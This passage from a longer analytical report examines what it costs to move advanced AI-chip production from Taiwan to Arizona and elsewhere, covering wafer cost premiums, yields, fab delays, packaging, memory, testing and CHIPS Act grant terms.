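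That calculation leaves out the cost of tying up the extra $3 billion. If investors want a return of 8 percent a year, the gap in the first year rises to about 15 percent. The inputs are illustrative, but they show that accountants could reasonably reach very different estimates for the same plant, depending on whether they include this cost.

In 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group compared the cost of building a fab and running it for ten years. They found that an American fab cost roughly 30 percent more than one in Taiwan or South Korea, and up to 50 percent more than one in China. They attributed 40 to 70 percent of the American disadvantage to government incentives. Without those incentives, a 30 percent gap would shrink to between 9 and 18 percent. The association was lobbying for chip subsidies at the time, and the study predates the CHIPS Act,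 so the 30 percent figure is a poor guide to what a firm faces now.

The prices TSMC charges customers need not follow its costs. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost AMD between 5 and 20 percent more. Few other customers have given a figure. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that wafer prices vary with the technology and where the wafers are made, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, but the report gave no amounts.

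Su's range fits TechInsights' estimate if TSMC wants to keep the same percentage margin in both places, because it would then raise prices in proportion to costs. But TSMC could recover the extra cost with a much smaller increase. Its costs are only about a third of its revenue, so raising prices by a little over 3 percent would cover a 10 percent rise in costs.

### What TSMC's margin shows

TSMC reports how much its overseas fabs reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to make the chips. In January, on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wendell Huang forecast that new overseas fabs would reduce the margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. By October, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, he expected a loss of nearly 2 points for 2026 and still expected 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more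 American fabs started up. Taiwan News reported a projected loss of 1 to 2 points for 2025, so the early costs have come in at or below the bottom of the initial 2-to-3-point forecast.

TSMC had revenue of $122 billion in 2025 and expects about 44 percent more in 2026, so losing two points of gross margin to its overseas fabs will reduce its gross profit by about $3.5 billion this year. The company can afford that, with a gross margin of 66.4 percent in the third quarter. But after TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July, Chen (2026), in *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*, reported that investors worried more about profitability than about the size of the investment.

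It is tempting to read "2 points" as a small cost gap, but the figure averages the overseas fabs with a much larger business in Taiwan. If the new overseas fabs bring in a share s of revenue, and their margin is g points below the margin elsewhere, the company's overall margin falls by

s × g

TSMC's guidance does not give the overseas fabs' share of revenue. If that share is 10 percent, a 2-point drop in the company's margin means that the overseas fabs have a margin 20 points lower than the rest of the company. They would spend about 52 cents to make a dollar's worth of chips, while the other fabs spend 32 cents. That cost gap of more than 60 percent is far above TechInsights' figure, and it would be larger if the overseas share were smaller.

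Location explains only part of this. The overseas total includes a Japanese fab that makes older, cheaper chips, and any new fab incurs equipment costs before it is full. New production lowers margins in Taiwan too. Wendell Huang said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he expected the start-up of 2-nanometre production, which is all in Taiwan, to take 3 to 4 percentage points off TSMC's margin in the second half of the year. TSMC began 3-nanometre production in late 2022 and did not expect that node's margin to reach the company average until 2026.

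A new node eventually becomes profitable, and the first Arizona fab seems to be following that pattern. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that it was contributing to profits by July. The overseas loss will still widen because TSMC keeps opening new plants. The margin figure is therefore good evidence of what expansion costs TSMC's shareholders in a given year, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much more a mature Arizona fab costs to run.

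| Estimate | Size | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights, 2025 | Under 10% | TSMC's cost of processing a wafer | Delays |
| AMD, 2025 | 5–20% | The price AMD pays | TSMC's own costs |
| Industry association, 2020 | About 30% over Taiwan | Ten years of building and running a fab, with incentives | The CHIPS Act and later experience in Arizona |
| TSMC, October 2026 | Nearly 2 points of gross margin | All new overseas fabs, including half-filled ones | The gap at any one fab |

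A premium of 5 to 20 percent seems most reasonable for a mature fab making the same chips. Su had actual prices to work from, and TechInsights' estimate and the industry study's estimate without incentives are both close to that range.

### How comparable Arizona's yields are

A plant with high running costs can make up for some of them by producing more good dies per wafer. For example, raising yield from 70 to 74 percent lowers the cost of each good die by about 5 percent, which would offset about half of a 10 percent higher cost per wafer.

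The 4-point advantage reported for Arizona in 2024 would be enough to do this, but the evidence for it is thin. Hawkins (2024), in *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan’s in win for U.S. push*, got the figure from one person who had listened to TSMC's Rick Cassidy on a webinar. TSMC would not comment on it directly. The fab had been running trial wafers for only about six months, and "comparable facilities" in Taiwan could mean several things.

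The yield comparison also depends on the size of the chip. Apple's phone processors were reportedly among the first products at the Arizona fab, and they are much smaller than accelerator dies. Suppose 90 percent of dies measuring 1 square centimetre work in Taiwan and 94 percent work in Arizona. If defects fall at random, yields on a die of 8 square centimetres would be about 43 percent in Taiwan and 61 percent in Arizona. A small difference on a phone chip can become a much larger one on an accelerator, whichever fab is ahead, so the 4 points can't be assumed to apply to Nvidia's chips.

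In January 2026, Wei said that Arizona's yield or defect density was "almost equal to Taiwan". This is less impressive than a 4-point lead but more useful, because the fab had by then been in volume production for over a year. Defect density is also a fairer comparison because it does not depend on die size. Wei gave no numbers and has an interest in reassuring American customers, but they can count their own good dies, so he would struggle to hide a serious problem for long. Yield probably now adds little to the cost of making chips in Arizona.

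### From the price of a wafer to the price of an accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell is a good example because TSMC already makes dies for it in Arizona. Each accelerator uses two dies of about 8 square centimetres each, and a wafer has room for about 60 dies. If 70 percent work, which is near the middle of Epoch AI's range for advanced nodes, the wafer gives 42 good dies, enough for 21 accelerators.

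The calculation uses Epoch AI's figure of $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer. Blackwell's 4-nanometre wafers probably cost somewhat less, so this slightly overstates the effect. At $20,000 a wafer, each accelerator contains about $950 of processed wafer ($20,000 divided by 21). Nvidia does not publish a price list, but Jensen Huang told CNBC in 2024 that Blackwell would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. The table uses the lower end and assumes that Nvidia passes on the whole increase.

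| Premium on the wafer | Extra cost per accelerator | Increase on a $30,000 price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $95 | 0.3% |
| 20% | $190 | 0.6% |
| 30% | $286 | 1.0% |
| 50% | $476 | 1.6% |

The wafer accounts for about 3 percent of the accelerator's price, so even the 50 percent premium that Chang described would raise that price by less than 2 percent. If only half the dies worked, a 30 percent premium would add $400, or 1.3 percent. Because Nvidia's profit makes up most of the price, the effect is even smaller than Akimitsu's point about cost shares would suggest.

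Moving the rest of the supply chain would cost more. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, one version of Blackwell, costs around $6,400 to produce, including memory and packaging. If every part of that cost rose by 30 percent, the accelerator would cost about $1,900 more to make, or 6 percent of its selling price. A cloud company that is short of accelerators would probably be willing to pay this.

### Why a firm might still refuse

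The increase is so small that it might seem irrational for Nvidia to leave any production in Taiwan. If each accelerator costs $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000, Nvidia earns about $23,600 on it. Suppose that Nvidia pays a 20 percent wafer premium, or $190, to have one made in Arizona, and that it could still sell that accelerator in a year when Taiwan's plants were shut. The premium is worth paying if the yearly chance of a shutdown is above about 0.8 percent ($190 divided by $23,600). Even a 10 percent chance of an invasion over a decade, or about 1 percent a year, would justify it.

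As long as the dies must go to Taiwan for packaging, Nvidia pays the wafer premium every year but gets no benefit from it if Taiwan is cut off. This is probably the best reason for a customer to refuse a premium of even 10 percent.

The company that pays for the move also gets only part of the benefit. If Nvidia kept some supply during a blockade, its customers, their customers and the US government would all gain, but none of them pays Nvidia a premium now for that possibility. A competitor that stayed in Taiwan would have slightly lower costs in every normal year. An extra $190 per accelerator comes to $190 million for every million sold, so Nvidia's purchasing managers have a reason to fight over it even if customers wouldn't notice.

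TSMC hesitates to move production because its engineers are scarce and it can usually add capacity faster near its existing plants. Wei told investors in January that most of the new capacity was going into Taiwan for this reason, even though TSMC was also speeding up in Arizona. When customers are waiting for chips, the profit TSMC loses by building more slowly elsewhere may be much larger than the extra cost of each wafer.

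### Why American plants have been late

TSMC's first Arizona plant is planned to process 20,000 wafers a month at full output. At $20,000 a wafer, it would bring in $4.8 billion a year, about $3.2 billion of it gross profit at TSMC's present margin. If processing in Arizona costs 10 percent more, the extra expense is about $160 million a year. A one-year delay would therefore postpone about 20 times as much profit as the higher costs would remove in a year. TSMC may recover some of the postponed profit if demand lasts, but a customer that needed the chips in 2026 might not wait.

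The usual comparison of construction times exaggerates Arizona's disadvantage. The first fab there reached volume production about three and a half years after construction began in 2021. TechPowerUp reported nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, against about two in Taiwan, but the five years seem to run from the announcement in 2020. Three and a half years is still slow, though other American projects have been delayed longer.

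| Project | First target | Later target | Reported cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few skilled installers |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | Uncertainty about subsidies, among other reasons |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Slow subsidies, according to trade press |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Labour, supplies and environmental review |
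| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | Change of site |

Most of these dates and causes come from the Congressional Research Service, which relied largely on companies' announcements and press reports. Samsung announced its delay in December 2023 and TSMC announced the delay to its second fab in January 2024, while both were waiting for CHIPS Act money. Each reached preliminary terms with the Commerce Department in April 2024. The uncertainty about funding was real, but the companies had some choice about what to blame for the delays, and negotiating for grants gave them a reason to blame that uncertainty.

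The labour shortage at the first TSMC fab is better documented. The company wanted to bring experienced workers from Taiwan, and a council of Arizona construction unions objected. The two sides settled in December 2023, when TSMC reportedly agreed to support training and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad. Later fabs on the same site should benefit, since the company now knows which contractors it can rely on and some local workers have done the job before.

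Permits also caused trouble. Wei complained in early 2025 that every step in Arizona required a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. He said that TSMC had hired experts to work through the regulations with local government, and that they had established 18,000 rules at a cost of $35 million. That is tiny compared with the $65 billion that TSMC then planned to spend on the campus, so the delay probably cost more.

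Micron's delay has several explanations. The company said it had revised its timetable after seeing how long other fabs, including TSMC's in Arizona, took to build. The county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies. Micron also planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands, and it reportedly changed the schedule after federal officials commented on how it would deal with the environmental effects. All of these may have contributed, and none concerns the cost of running a memory plant in New York.

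Amkor, the packaging contractor, moved its planned plant to another location in Peoria, and the start date slipped by a year. Press reports linked the move to residents' fears that industrial chemicals would get through the city's water treatment system. The city attributed it to market demand and a larger project. Both explanations could be true, since a bigger plant would have worried residents more. The delay prolongs the Arizona fab's dependence on packaging in Taiwan.

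Intel and Samsung had trouble finding customers, which hiring more electricians would not have solved. In February 2025, Intel said its Ohio fab would open in 2030 instead of 2026, citing business needs and market demand. In July, it said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers. Samsung's Texas fab lacked a large customer until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract that same month.

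### The risk of an empty fab

Most of a fab's costs stay the same whether it is full or not. If equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost of a wafer at full output, and the other costs rise and fall with production, a fab running at a share u of its capacity has a cost per wafer of

2/(3u) + 1/3

compared with 1 for a full fab. At 80 percent of capacity, each wafer costs 17 percent more, and at half capacity it costs 67 percent more. A fab in Taiwan that is 87 percent full has about the same cost per wafer as a full one that is 10 percent more expensive to run. For a company choosing a site, a reliable set of customers can therefore be worth more than a cheap location.

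Intel finds it hard to get chip designers as customers because they have to commit so early. Wei told TSMC's investors that a designer needs two or three years to make full use of an advanced process, and another one or two to reach volume production after approving the product. In July, explaining why he did not fear his competitors, he said that choosing a foundry was "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". Intel's struggles suggest that he is right. Intel doesn't want to finish an expensive fab until designers commit, but they want to see a working process first.

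TSMC avoids much of this in Arizona. A customer that already uses its 4-nanometre process in Taiwan can use the same process in Phoenix without redesigning the chip, though it will want to check the first samples. Apple reportedly compared Arizona-made chips with Taiwanese ones before accepting them. TSMC can also move orders between its own plants to keep a new fab busy. Intel has no foundry business running at capacity elsewhere from which it could move orders to its Ohio site.

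Even TSMC worries about building too much. Wei told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, because a careless investment of more than $50 billion a year would be a disaster for the company. He questioned the big cloud companies about their plans and checked their finances. By July TSMC was also tracking data centre construction and rack supply to make sure its chips would not sit in storage. Wei said he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but that their combined forecasts were not accurate.

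If demand fell, Arizona could be more exposed than Taiwan. A company with spare capacity in two places would normally fill the cheaper one first, unless contracts or tariffs gave it a reason not to. TSMC has kept some freedom to adjust its spending by giving no firm schedule for the additional $100 billion it pledged in July. Wei said the pace would depend on the market and on customers' demand.

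### What limits relocation most

For accelerators, cost is the weakest of the three limits. A 20 percent premium on wafers adds well under 1 percent to the price of a Blackwell, and TSMC can pay for new plants from its record profits. Cost would matter more for cheap chips with thin margins, or for a company as short of money as Intel was in 2025.

Customer demand seems to determine whether a plant goes ahead. TSMC's second Arizona fab is the clearest case. Its expected start had slipped from 2026 to as late as 2028, but then customers began asking for more AI chips than TSMC could make. In January 2026 the company moved the start up to the second half of 2027, and an executive credited AI demand. Over much the same period, Intel delayed its Ohio project because it had too few orders. Both companies were building under the same federal programme and faced the same shortage of skilled workers,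 so those conditions can't explain why TSMC sped up and Intel slowed down. Intel's finances also differed from TSMC's, and its process was less proven, but both are reasons customers stayed away.

Once a new fab has customers, the constraint is how long it takes to start production. According to 张, TSMC now expects the second fab to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, which is earlier than it planned two years ago but later than the 2026 date it gave when it announced the project.

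## What firms have moved so far

Companies have pledged hundreds of billions of dollars for chip plants outside Taiwan. As far as their announcements show, only one of these new plants, TSMC's first Arizona fab, was making dies for leading accelerators in volume by December 2026. Those dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

News reports often fail to distinguish a pledged plant from a working one. After a company commits the money, it has to build the plant, install hundreds of machines and run trial wafers until yields are acceptable and customers approve the results. TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025, about two years before it expects volume output there, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

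| Plant | Product | Stage in December 2026 | Volume output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | N4 logic | Volume output | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | N3 logic | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | N2 and A16 logic | Construction | By the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth fab | N2 and A16 logic | Site preparation, as of July | No date |
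| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | Logic, newer nodes | Broke ground December 4 | No date |
| TSMC Arizona, first packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No official date |
| Intel, Chandler, Arizona | 18A logic | Volume output | Since late 2025 |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | Logic | Construction | 2030 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm logic | Construction, as of September | Start-up planned for 2026 |
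| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | N3 logic | Construction | 2028 |
| Rapidus, Chitose, Japan | 2 nm logic | Trial production | 2027 |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | Packaging and test | Construction | Early 2028 |
| SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM packaging | Broke ground August 27 | Second half of 2028 |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho | Memory wafers | Construction | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Clay, New York | Memory wafers | Construction | Third quarter of 2030 |

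Future dates in the table are company targets. Those for Samsung, Rapidus, Amkor, SK hynix and Micron's Idaho fab come from announcements in 2024 and 2025, so some may have changed.

### The $265 billion pledge

In 2020, TSMC chose Phoenix for a single fab and planned to spend $12 billion on it. It later added a second fab and raised the planned spending to about $40 billion (TSMC, 2022), and a third fab brought the figure to $65 billion in 2024. The company added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion.

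Some reports wrongly put TSMC's Arizona investment at $365 billion. At the Phoenix groundbreaking on December 4, Wei spoke of investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump added this to the existing total of $265 billion. *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026) reports that Lutnick twice used the lower number in his own speech, then apologised and changed it after Trump said "365" in his ear. The Commerce Department later posted the higher figure too. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the money it announced in July, and that its official Arizona investment "remains US$265 billion" (Reuters, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026).

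The correct figure still covers many years of planned spending. It is more than four times TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026, which is $60 billion to $64 billion. The $44 billion that Taiwan's government had approved for the American subsidiary by July is probably a better guide to what TSMC has spent or will spend soon.

TSMC says on its website that its plans for six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre are "underway", although some of these plants have no production date. It lists separately the further plants it announced in July, which it only intends to build.

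It is also unclear what the latest $100 billion will buy. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes four more fabs for 2-nanometre or newer chips. But when Wei told analysts in July that there would probably be four or more new plants, he confirmed, when asked, that he was counting packaging plants as well as wafer fabs. Since packaging is the step Arizona lacks, the split between fabs and packaging plants may matter more than the total.

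### Logic fabs in the United States and Japan

Chen reported in July that TSMC would begin moving equipment into its second Arizona fab in the fourth quarter of 2026, and by the October earnings call the move had started. Lutnick attended the groundbreaking for the third fab in April 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Visits TSMC Arizona Fabrication Facility*). TSMC plans to begin equipping it in September 2027.

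TSMC is allowing about nine months between the first equipment and volume output at the second fab. At that pace the third would reach volume output around the middle of 2028, but TSMC's official target is the end of the decade. The longer schedule makes sense because N2 uses a new type of transistor and the Arizona staff will have more to learn. A16, which TSMC also plans to make there, is a later version of N2 with power wiring on the back of the chip.

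TSMC's fourth and fifth fabs in Arizona have no production dates. Under an earlier TSMC plan described by the Arizona Technology Council, the fourth would make N2 and A16 chips, the fifth and sixth would use newer processes, and the schedule would depend on customers. TSMC has since bought a second piece of land, and the whole site now covers about 2,000 acres, according to 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀*.

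TSMC may also build in Texas, where 张 reports that it has sent a team to assess sites. It is separately discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, though Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any such fab.

Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, may become a second American source of advanced AI chips. Samsung's contract with Tesla covers a 2-nanometre chip called AI6, which Musk wants to use for AI training as well as for cars and robots. Samsung said in 2025 that the fab would begin operating in 2026. *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"* (황, 2026) reports that the company was still building the plant in September 2026. Samsung's existing fab in Austin makes older kinds of chip.

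Intel is the only American company with a leading-edge fab in production in the United States. In October 2025 it announced that Fab 52, in Chandler, Arizona, was fully operational on 18A, a process that Intel compares with TSMC's 2-nanometre generation. The first products it named were its own laptop and server processors. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would use 18A for a chip it did not name. If that chip or another customer's accelerator reached volume production, the United States would have a source of accelerator dies that doesn't depend on TSMC.

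In Japan, TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto has been in mass production since the end of 2024 (The Tribune's *TSMC accelerates US expansion, eyes Arizona as global semiconductor hub*). It makes older kinds of chips, and TSMC is expanding it for image sensors. TSMC is also expanding in Germany to make car and industrial chips. Neither plant can replace a Taiwanese accelerator fab, although all of them are often counted together in announcements of overseas investment.

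Kumamoto's second fab will be more relevant. TSMC planned it for 6- and 7-nanometre chips, but in April 2026 changed the plan to 3 nanometres, the node that Rubin uses, with volume production in 2028 (TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)).

Rapidus, founded in 2022 with heavy backing from the Japanese government, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. It started a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and showed working transistors that July. That is still far from making large dies with a good yield, and Rapidus has no earlier node on which to practise. The fab is worth watching, but its output is too uncertain for buyers to rely on when planning accelerator supplies for the next few years.

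### What the Arizona fab makes

TSMC does not publish the product mix of its first Arizona fab, but Apple, Nvidia and AMD have each announced work there. According to GeekRadar, Apple expects the fab to produce more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, including chips for iPhones, iPads and watches.

That allows a rough estimate of how much room Apple leaves for everyone else. The number of wafers it needs is

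chips ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

A wafer has room for about 640 dies of 1 square centimetre, roughly the size of a phone processor. If 90 percent work, Apple's 100 million chips would take about 174,000 wafers. The fab's planned output is 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, so Apple would use nearly three-quarters of that. But watch chips and other small parts take up less space. If the average die measured half a square centimetre and 95 percent worked, Apple would need about 80,000 wafers, or a third of the output.

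On these assumptions, between a quarter and two-thirds of the fab's wafers are left for other customers. If Nvidia took all of them, it could make about 1.4 million to 3.4 million Blackwell accelerators a year, at 21 per wafer. That is an upper limit, because customers besides Nvidia want wafers too and the fab may not have reached its full planned output. Still, the estimate shows that Arizona could supply a substantial number of accelerator dies while making more chips for phones and watches than for data centres. Chip counts are a poor guide to how the fab's capacity is divided, since one Blackwell die takes up as much silicon as eight phone processors.

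AMD (2026) announced that it and TSMC had "brought up and validated" its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Arizona, which means that sample chips from the fab worked as they should. The announcement gave no production volume. AMD also plans to make the sixth generation, which it already sells, in Arizona on the 2-nanometre process. TSMC's first 2-nanometre fab there is not due until the end of the decade, so unless TSMC finishes early, Arizona will start making these processors some years after their launch.

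AMD also plans to use A14, the generation after N2 and A16, in Arizona for future high-performance products. These could include accelerators, but AMD has not named any or given a date.

The first fab also can't make dies for Rubin, because it has no 3-nanometre process. The second fab could make them from 2027 if Nvidia chooses to use it.

### Packaging is further behind

In October 2025, Jensen Huang signed the first US-made Blackwell wafer in Phoenix, and Nvidia announced that Blackwell had reached volume production there. Nvidia sends these wafers to Taiwan for packaging, according to Zuhair's *TSMC ‘Scrambles’ to Bring Advanced Packaging to the U.S*.

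TSMC started early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. It has not announced when the plant will open or which products it will handle. Taiwan's *Liberty Times*, which Zuhair cites, expected TSMC to save time by converting an area set aside for a fab and to finish the plant by the end of 2027. That would be quick for a plant at this stage, especially since packaging equipment alone takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

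Amkor's plant in Peoria, a short drive from the TSMC site, is a second option. When Amkor broke ground in October 2025, it raised the planned investment to $7 billion and said it expected to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. TSMC and Amkor had agreed a year earlier that Amkor would package and test some of the Arizona fab's chips, using TSMC's processes, including CoWoS. Apple will be the plant's first and largest customer, so accelerators will again share the plant with phone chips.

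TSMC could spend more on packaging, testing, mask making and a few other items in 2026 alone than Amkor plans to spend on the whole Peoria site. It set aside 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget for these items, or between $6 billion and $13 billion.

Intel could help sooner because it already has packaging plants, including one it opened in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, in January 2024. Its EMIB process places small silicon bridges inside the board beneath the chips, so it doesn't need the large interposer that CoWoS uses. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to carry power and signals to the latest memory.

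Wei welcomed competition from Intel's EMIB-T when an analyst asked about it in July, saying that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". TSMC can sell more wafers if Intel packages more chips, and wafers bring in most of TSMC's revenue. Advanced packaging brought in only a little over 10 percent in 2025 (Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*).

Intel's packaging customers are less certain. Zuhair repeats reports that Microsoft, Qualcomm, Apple and Tesla intend to use Intel's packaging. Microsoft and Qualcomm both design accelerators for data centres, and Tesla designs AI chips, but the reports are of intentions, not orders or finished products. TSMC also has a technical lead for now. Wei said in October that TSMC was already mass-producing packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that he believed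 no other company could.

Intel might eventually package dies from Arizona in New Mexico, producing an accelerator that is neither fabricated nor packaged in Taiwan. Nvidia can't simply send its current Blackwell dies there, because it designed them for CoWoS. The first accelerator made this way will probably be one designed for Intel's process from the start. Its memory would still come mostly from Korea.

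Malaysia is the other important place for packaging outside Taiwan. Intel announced a $7 billion expansion there in 2021, including advanced packaging in Penang. ASE opened its fifth Penang plant in February 2025, part of a plan to expand its floor space there from about 1 million to 3.4 million square feet. Much of the work will be ordinary packaging for cars and consumer products, so floor space is only a loose measure of capacity for accelerators. South Korea's large HBM exports to Malaysia suggest more strongly that accelerators are packaged there, because HBM has few other uses. Some of those stacks may have been shipped on to other countries, but it would be surprising if none went into packages in Malaysia.

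TSMC is adding most of its own packaging capacity in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that the company could process 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025. An Arizona plant that packaged 10,000 a month, which would be ambitious for a new site, would add about a seventh to that. The plant's share of TSMC's total would be even smaller by the time it opened, because the company keeps adding lines in Taiwan.

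### Memory

On August 27, 2026, SK hynix broke ground on a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, that will package HBM. 황 puts the investment at more than $4 billion. When the company announced the project in April 2024, it planned to start mass production in the second half of 2028.

The Indiana plant will stack and finish memory dies, but the wafers will still come from South Korea. If South Korea were cut off, the plant could operate only until its stock of dies ran out. The plant would be most useful if American logic fabs and packaging plants were also working by then, because the stacks would not have to cross the Pacific twice.

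In January 2026, SK hynix also announced a 19 trillion won (about $13 billion) packaging plant in Cheongju, South Korea. The cost is roughly three times its investment in Indiana, so the American plant may add supply without much reducing the share of SK hynix's packaging done in South Korea.

Micron's project is more ambitious because it is building American fabs for the memory wafers themselves. It expected the first wafers from a new fab in Boise, Idaho, in mid-2027, and it broke ground on its New York site in January 2026. In 2025 it raised its planned American investment to about $200 billion, including $50 billion for research, and said it would also bring HBM packaging to the United States. If Micron does all this, it will be the first company able to make HBM in America from blank wafer to finished stack.

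After the Idaho fab produces its first wafers, Micron still has to raise the yield of the memory dies, stack them and get each customer's approval, so Idaho is unlikely to supply much HBM before 2028. In the meantime, Micron is expanding in Asia, including in Taiwan. It started building an HBM packaging plant in Singapore in January 2025, and a year later it agreed to buy an existing fab site in Tongluo, Taiwan, for $1.8 billion.

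### Testing

Test capacity should be easier to move than a fab. Testers are self-contained machines that a contractor can buy and install in a fairly ordinary clean building. The contractor also needs the customer's test programs and engineers who can tell a faulty chip from a faulty test, but testing involves far fewer steps than the thousand or so in a wafer process.

The main contractors are still adding most of their accelerator testing capacity in Taiwan. In October 2024 ASE began building a plant in Kaohsiung, due to be completed in 2026, largely to test chips packaged with CoWoS. KYEC, reportedly Nvidia's main tester, agreed in 2024 to sell its Chinese business and said it would put the money into high-end testing in Taiwan. This was also a kind of relocation, but it made accelerator testing more concentrated in Taiwan.

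Firms have made a few moves towards the United States. ASE's American subsidiary, ISE Labs, opened a second California site in 2024, in San Jose, though it mostly tests new designs before mass production. In April 2025 Nvidia named Amkor and ASE's subsidiary SPIL as its partners for packaging and testing in Arizona. Amkor's plant will do both.

Test contractors probably have good reasons to stay in Taiwan for now. Final test comes after packaging, so a test house in Arizona would have nothing to test until someone packaged accelerators there. Wafer test could move earlier, since TSMC already makes the wafers in Phoenix, but neither TSMC nor Nvidia has made clear where the Arizona Blackwell wafers are tested.

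### Growth inside Taiwan and outside it

New plants abroad reduce Taiwan's share of production only if Taiwan's share of the new capacity is smaller than its share of existing capacity. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity at each site, so outsiders have to estimate it from the number of plants and the company's descriptions of them.

In October, Wei said that TSMC would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and 5 or 6 overseas. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* gives a total of nearly 25 fabs under construction worldwide, while 张's published transcript gives nearly 20. The lower total fits Wei's breakdown better, but on either figure most of the new plants are in Taiwan.

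TSMC already had 19 such plants in Taiwan and only one comparable plant abroad, its first Arizona fab, so Taiwan had 95 percent of the total. After the planned expansion, Taiwan would have 32 of 38 or 39 plants, about 83 percent. If TSMC also built the second Kumamoto fab and all 12 facilities in its American plan, but nothing more in Taiwan, Taiwan would still have 32 of 45, or 71 percent.

The count gives a small packaging plant the same weight as a huge fab, so the percentages could be well off. They also cover only TSMC's plants, and Samsung, Intel or Rapidus could lower Taiwan's share of world output further. But the direction seems right, with Taiwan's share likely to decline slowly while the number of advanced plants there rises by about two-thirds.

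Relocation differs by node. TSMC is quickly expanding its 2-nanometre (N2) capacity in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and expects yearly capacity to more than double in 2027, before any 2-nanometre fab opens in Arizona. It gives the newest node priority for land in Taiwan to keep production close to the researchers. The most advanced chips may therefore be made almost entirely in Taiwan until near the end of the decade.

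The 3-nanometre node, which currently matters more for accelerators, is spreading abroad faster. TSMC's existing 3-nanometre lines are all in Taiwan, but it plans new fabs in Tainan in the first half of 2027, Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, Tainan again in the first half of 2028, and Japan around late 2028. If the four new fabs are the same size and the existing lines have the capacity of four to eight such fabs, the share of capacity abroad will rise from zero to between 17 and 25 percent. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work, which would make the share abroad somewhat smaller.

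The City of Phoenix says about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips will be in Arizona once all the announced fabs are complete, which is the longer-term figure officials quote most often. It excludes N3 and N4 and has no date attached. It may also be out of date, because Wei gave the same figure in July 2025, when TSMC planned only six Arizona fabs, four of them for 2-nanometre or newer chips.

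Four more such fabs would double that part of the Arizona plan. If the original four were 30 percent of the total and the rest were in Taiwan, Taiwan's planned capacity was equal to about nine fabs. Eight fabs in Arizona would then be about 46 percent of the total, unless TSMC had also doubled its plans for Taiwan. Some of the four new plants may be for packaging, which would lower Arizona's share. Either the city repeated an old percentage or TSMC's plans for Taiwan have grown almost as fast as its plans for Arizona. The second explanation could be at least partly true, since 13 more plants are on the way in Taiwan.

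## Whether subsidies, tariffs and trade deals cause firms to move

TSMC has enlarged its Arizona plans four times since 2020. Each time, the US government was offering it money, threatening tariffs or both, and for most of that period customers also wanted more chips than TSMC could make. It is therefore hard to show that any given fab depended on a particular policy.

### How the CHIPS Act pays firms

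The Commerce Department awards CHIPS Act grants for particular projects and pays them in instalments. A company gets each instalment after it proves it has met a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum output. According to GAO, a milestone can have an expected date, which the company may miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it loses the instalment. Each project also has a clawback date. If the company hasn't finished the project by then, the department can demand back what it has paid.

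These terms protect taxpayers, but they make a grant less valuable to the company because it has to spend its own money first. If investors want a return of 8 percent a year, $1 billion that arrives four years after the spending is worth about $735 million at the time of the spending.

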